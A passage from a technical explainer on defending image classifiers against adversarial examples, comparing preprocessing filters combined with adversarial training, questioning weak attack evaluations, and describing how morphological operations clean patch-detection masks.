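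TABPDA ran for only ten steps, and even against the ImageNet network without preprocessing it left 16.1% accuracy, compared with 10.9% for a ten-step PGD variant. Under the other attacks, the preprocessor's advantage for adversarially trained networks grew with perturbation size, but under TABPDA it didn't. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the bilateral filter had been hiding useful gradients from the other attacks.

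Noise of this size would work even less well with an opening. Adding it to a flat region before a 3×3 opening leaves at least two thirds of the pixels more than 20 levels too dark. A closing has the opposite effect.

### Adding a filter to adversarial training

A filter in front of an adversarially trained network is worth having only if the pair is more robust than the network alone. *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples* (Lo and Patel, 2021) makes this comparison for several filters. Halftoning, a printing technique, rounds every value in each colour channel to 0 or 1 and passes the rounding error on to unprocessed neighbouring pixels, which roughly preserves the average brightness of an area.

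The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, mostly at 8/255. Each network trained with its preprocessing in place.

| Preprocessing | Adversarial training alone | With the preprocessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 51.15% | 44.59% | Lo and Patel |
| Non-local means, which averages similar patches | 51.15% | 44.67% | Lo and Patel |
| JPEG compression | 51.15% | 38.99% | Lo and Patel |
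| Halftoning | 51.15% | 60.01% | Lo and Patel |
| Random transformations | 45.30% and 46.89% (two methods) | 41.30% | Sitawarin and colleagues |
| Noise, then bilateral filter | 64.40% | 70.9% | Stalder and colleagues |

Blurring and non-local means are the filters in this table most similar to opening and closing, and both made the network less robust. Lo and Patel think these filters remove information that the network needs for the harder task of learning from attacked images. Clean accuracy also fell, from 83.31% to about 76%. An opening that deletes thin details could easily have the same effects, although nobody seems to have tested one with adversarial training.

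Halftoning appears to add almost nine points, but the attack took only five steps and used the identity in place of the halftoning gradient. The identity is a poor substitute because a small change to one pixel can flip many later ones. Lo and Patel count this difficulty as an advantage of their method. Another of their results suggests that the attacks were failing. Under an attack that multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them, a halftoning network scored 88.44%, almost the same as the 88.57% that halftoning reached with ordinary training and no attack.

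The gain from combining noise with a bilateral filter was measured with better tests, including AutoAttack with EOT. A larger network with the same preprocessing reached 73.00% accuracy in that test. Under plain AutoAttack it reached 74.32%, slightly above the 73.71% of the best earlier network without a post-training addition such as MeanSparse. But AutoAttack with EOT can overestimate robustness, as it did on Imagenette, where it left 85.46% accuracy and a better attack left 6.34%. Stalder and colleagues didn't train these networks with the filter alone or the noise alone, so the filter's share of the gain is unknown. In their smaller experiments, noise alone protected the network better than the filter alone.

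### Adversarial patches and the cleaning of masks

An adversarial patch is a small region, such as a printed sticker, where the attacker can choose any pixel values. A 50×50 patch covers about 5% of a 224×224 photograph. A 3×3 opening can delete only the thinnest bright details in the patch, and the attacker can draw wider ones. Deleting a solid bright 50×50 block would take an opening with a 51×51 square, which would also erase most of the objects in the picture.

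Two defences against patches, PatchZero and PAD, use morphology for a different task. They first locate the patch and record its position in a mask, a black-and-white image that marks the suspicious pixels. PatchZero trains a network to classify each pixel, then fills the marked area with an average colour. PAD needs no training on patches. It looks for regions that share little information with their surroundings and differ in image quality from the rest of the photograph.

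Such a mask usually starts with holes inside the patch and stray marks elsewhere, which both methods clean up with morphological operations. A 5×5 closing fills holes up to four pixels wide, and a 5×5 opening removes stray marks up to the same width. A dilation can extend the mask slightly to cover the patch's border.

The patch is much larger than the errors in the mask, which helps the defender. The filters also leave the photograph's fine detail intact outside the marked area. But if an attacker designs a patch that the locating step misses, the mask is empty, and neither opening nor closing can restore the patch to it.
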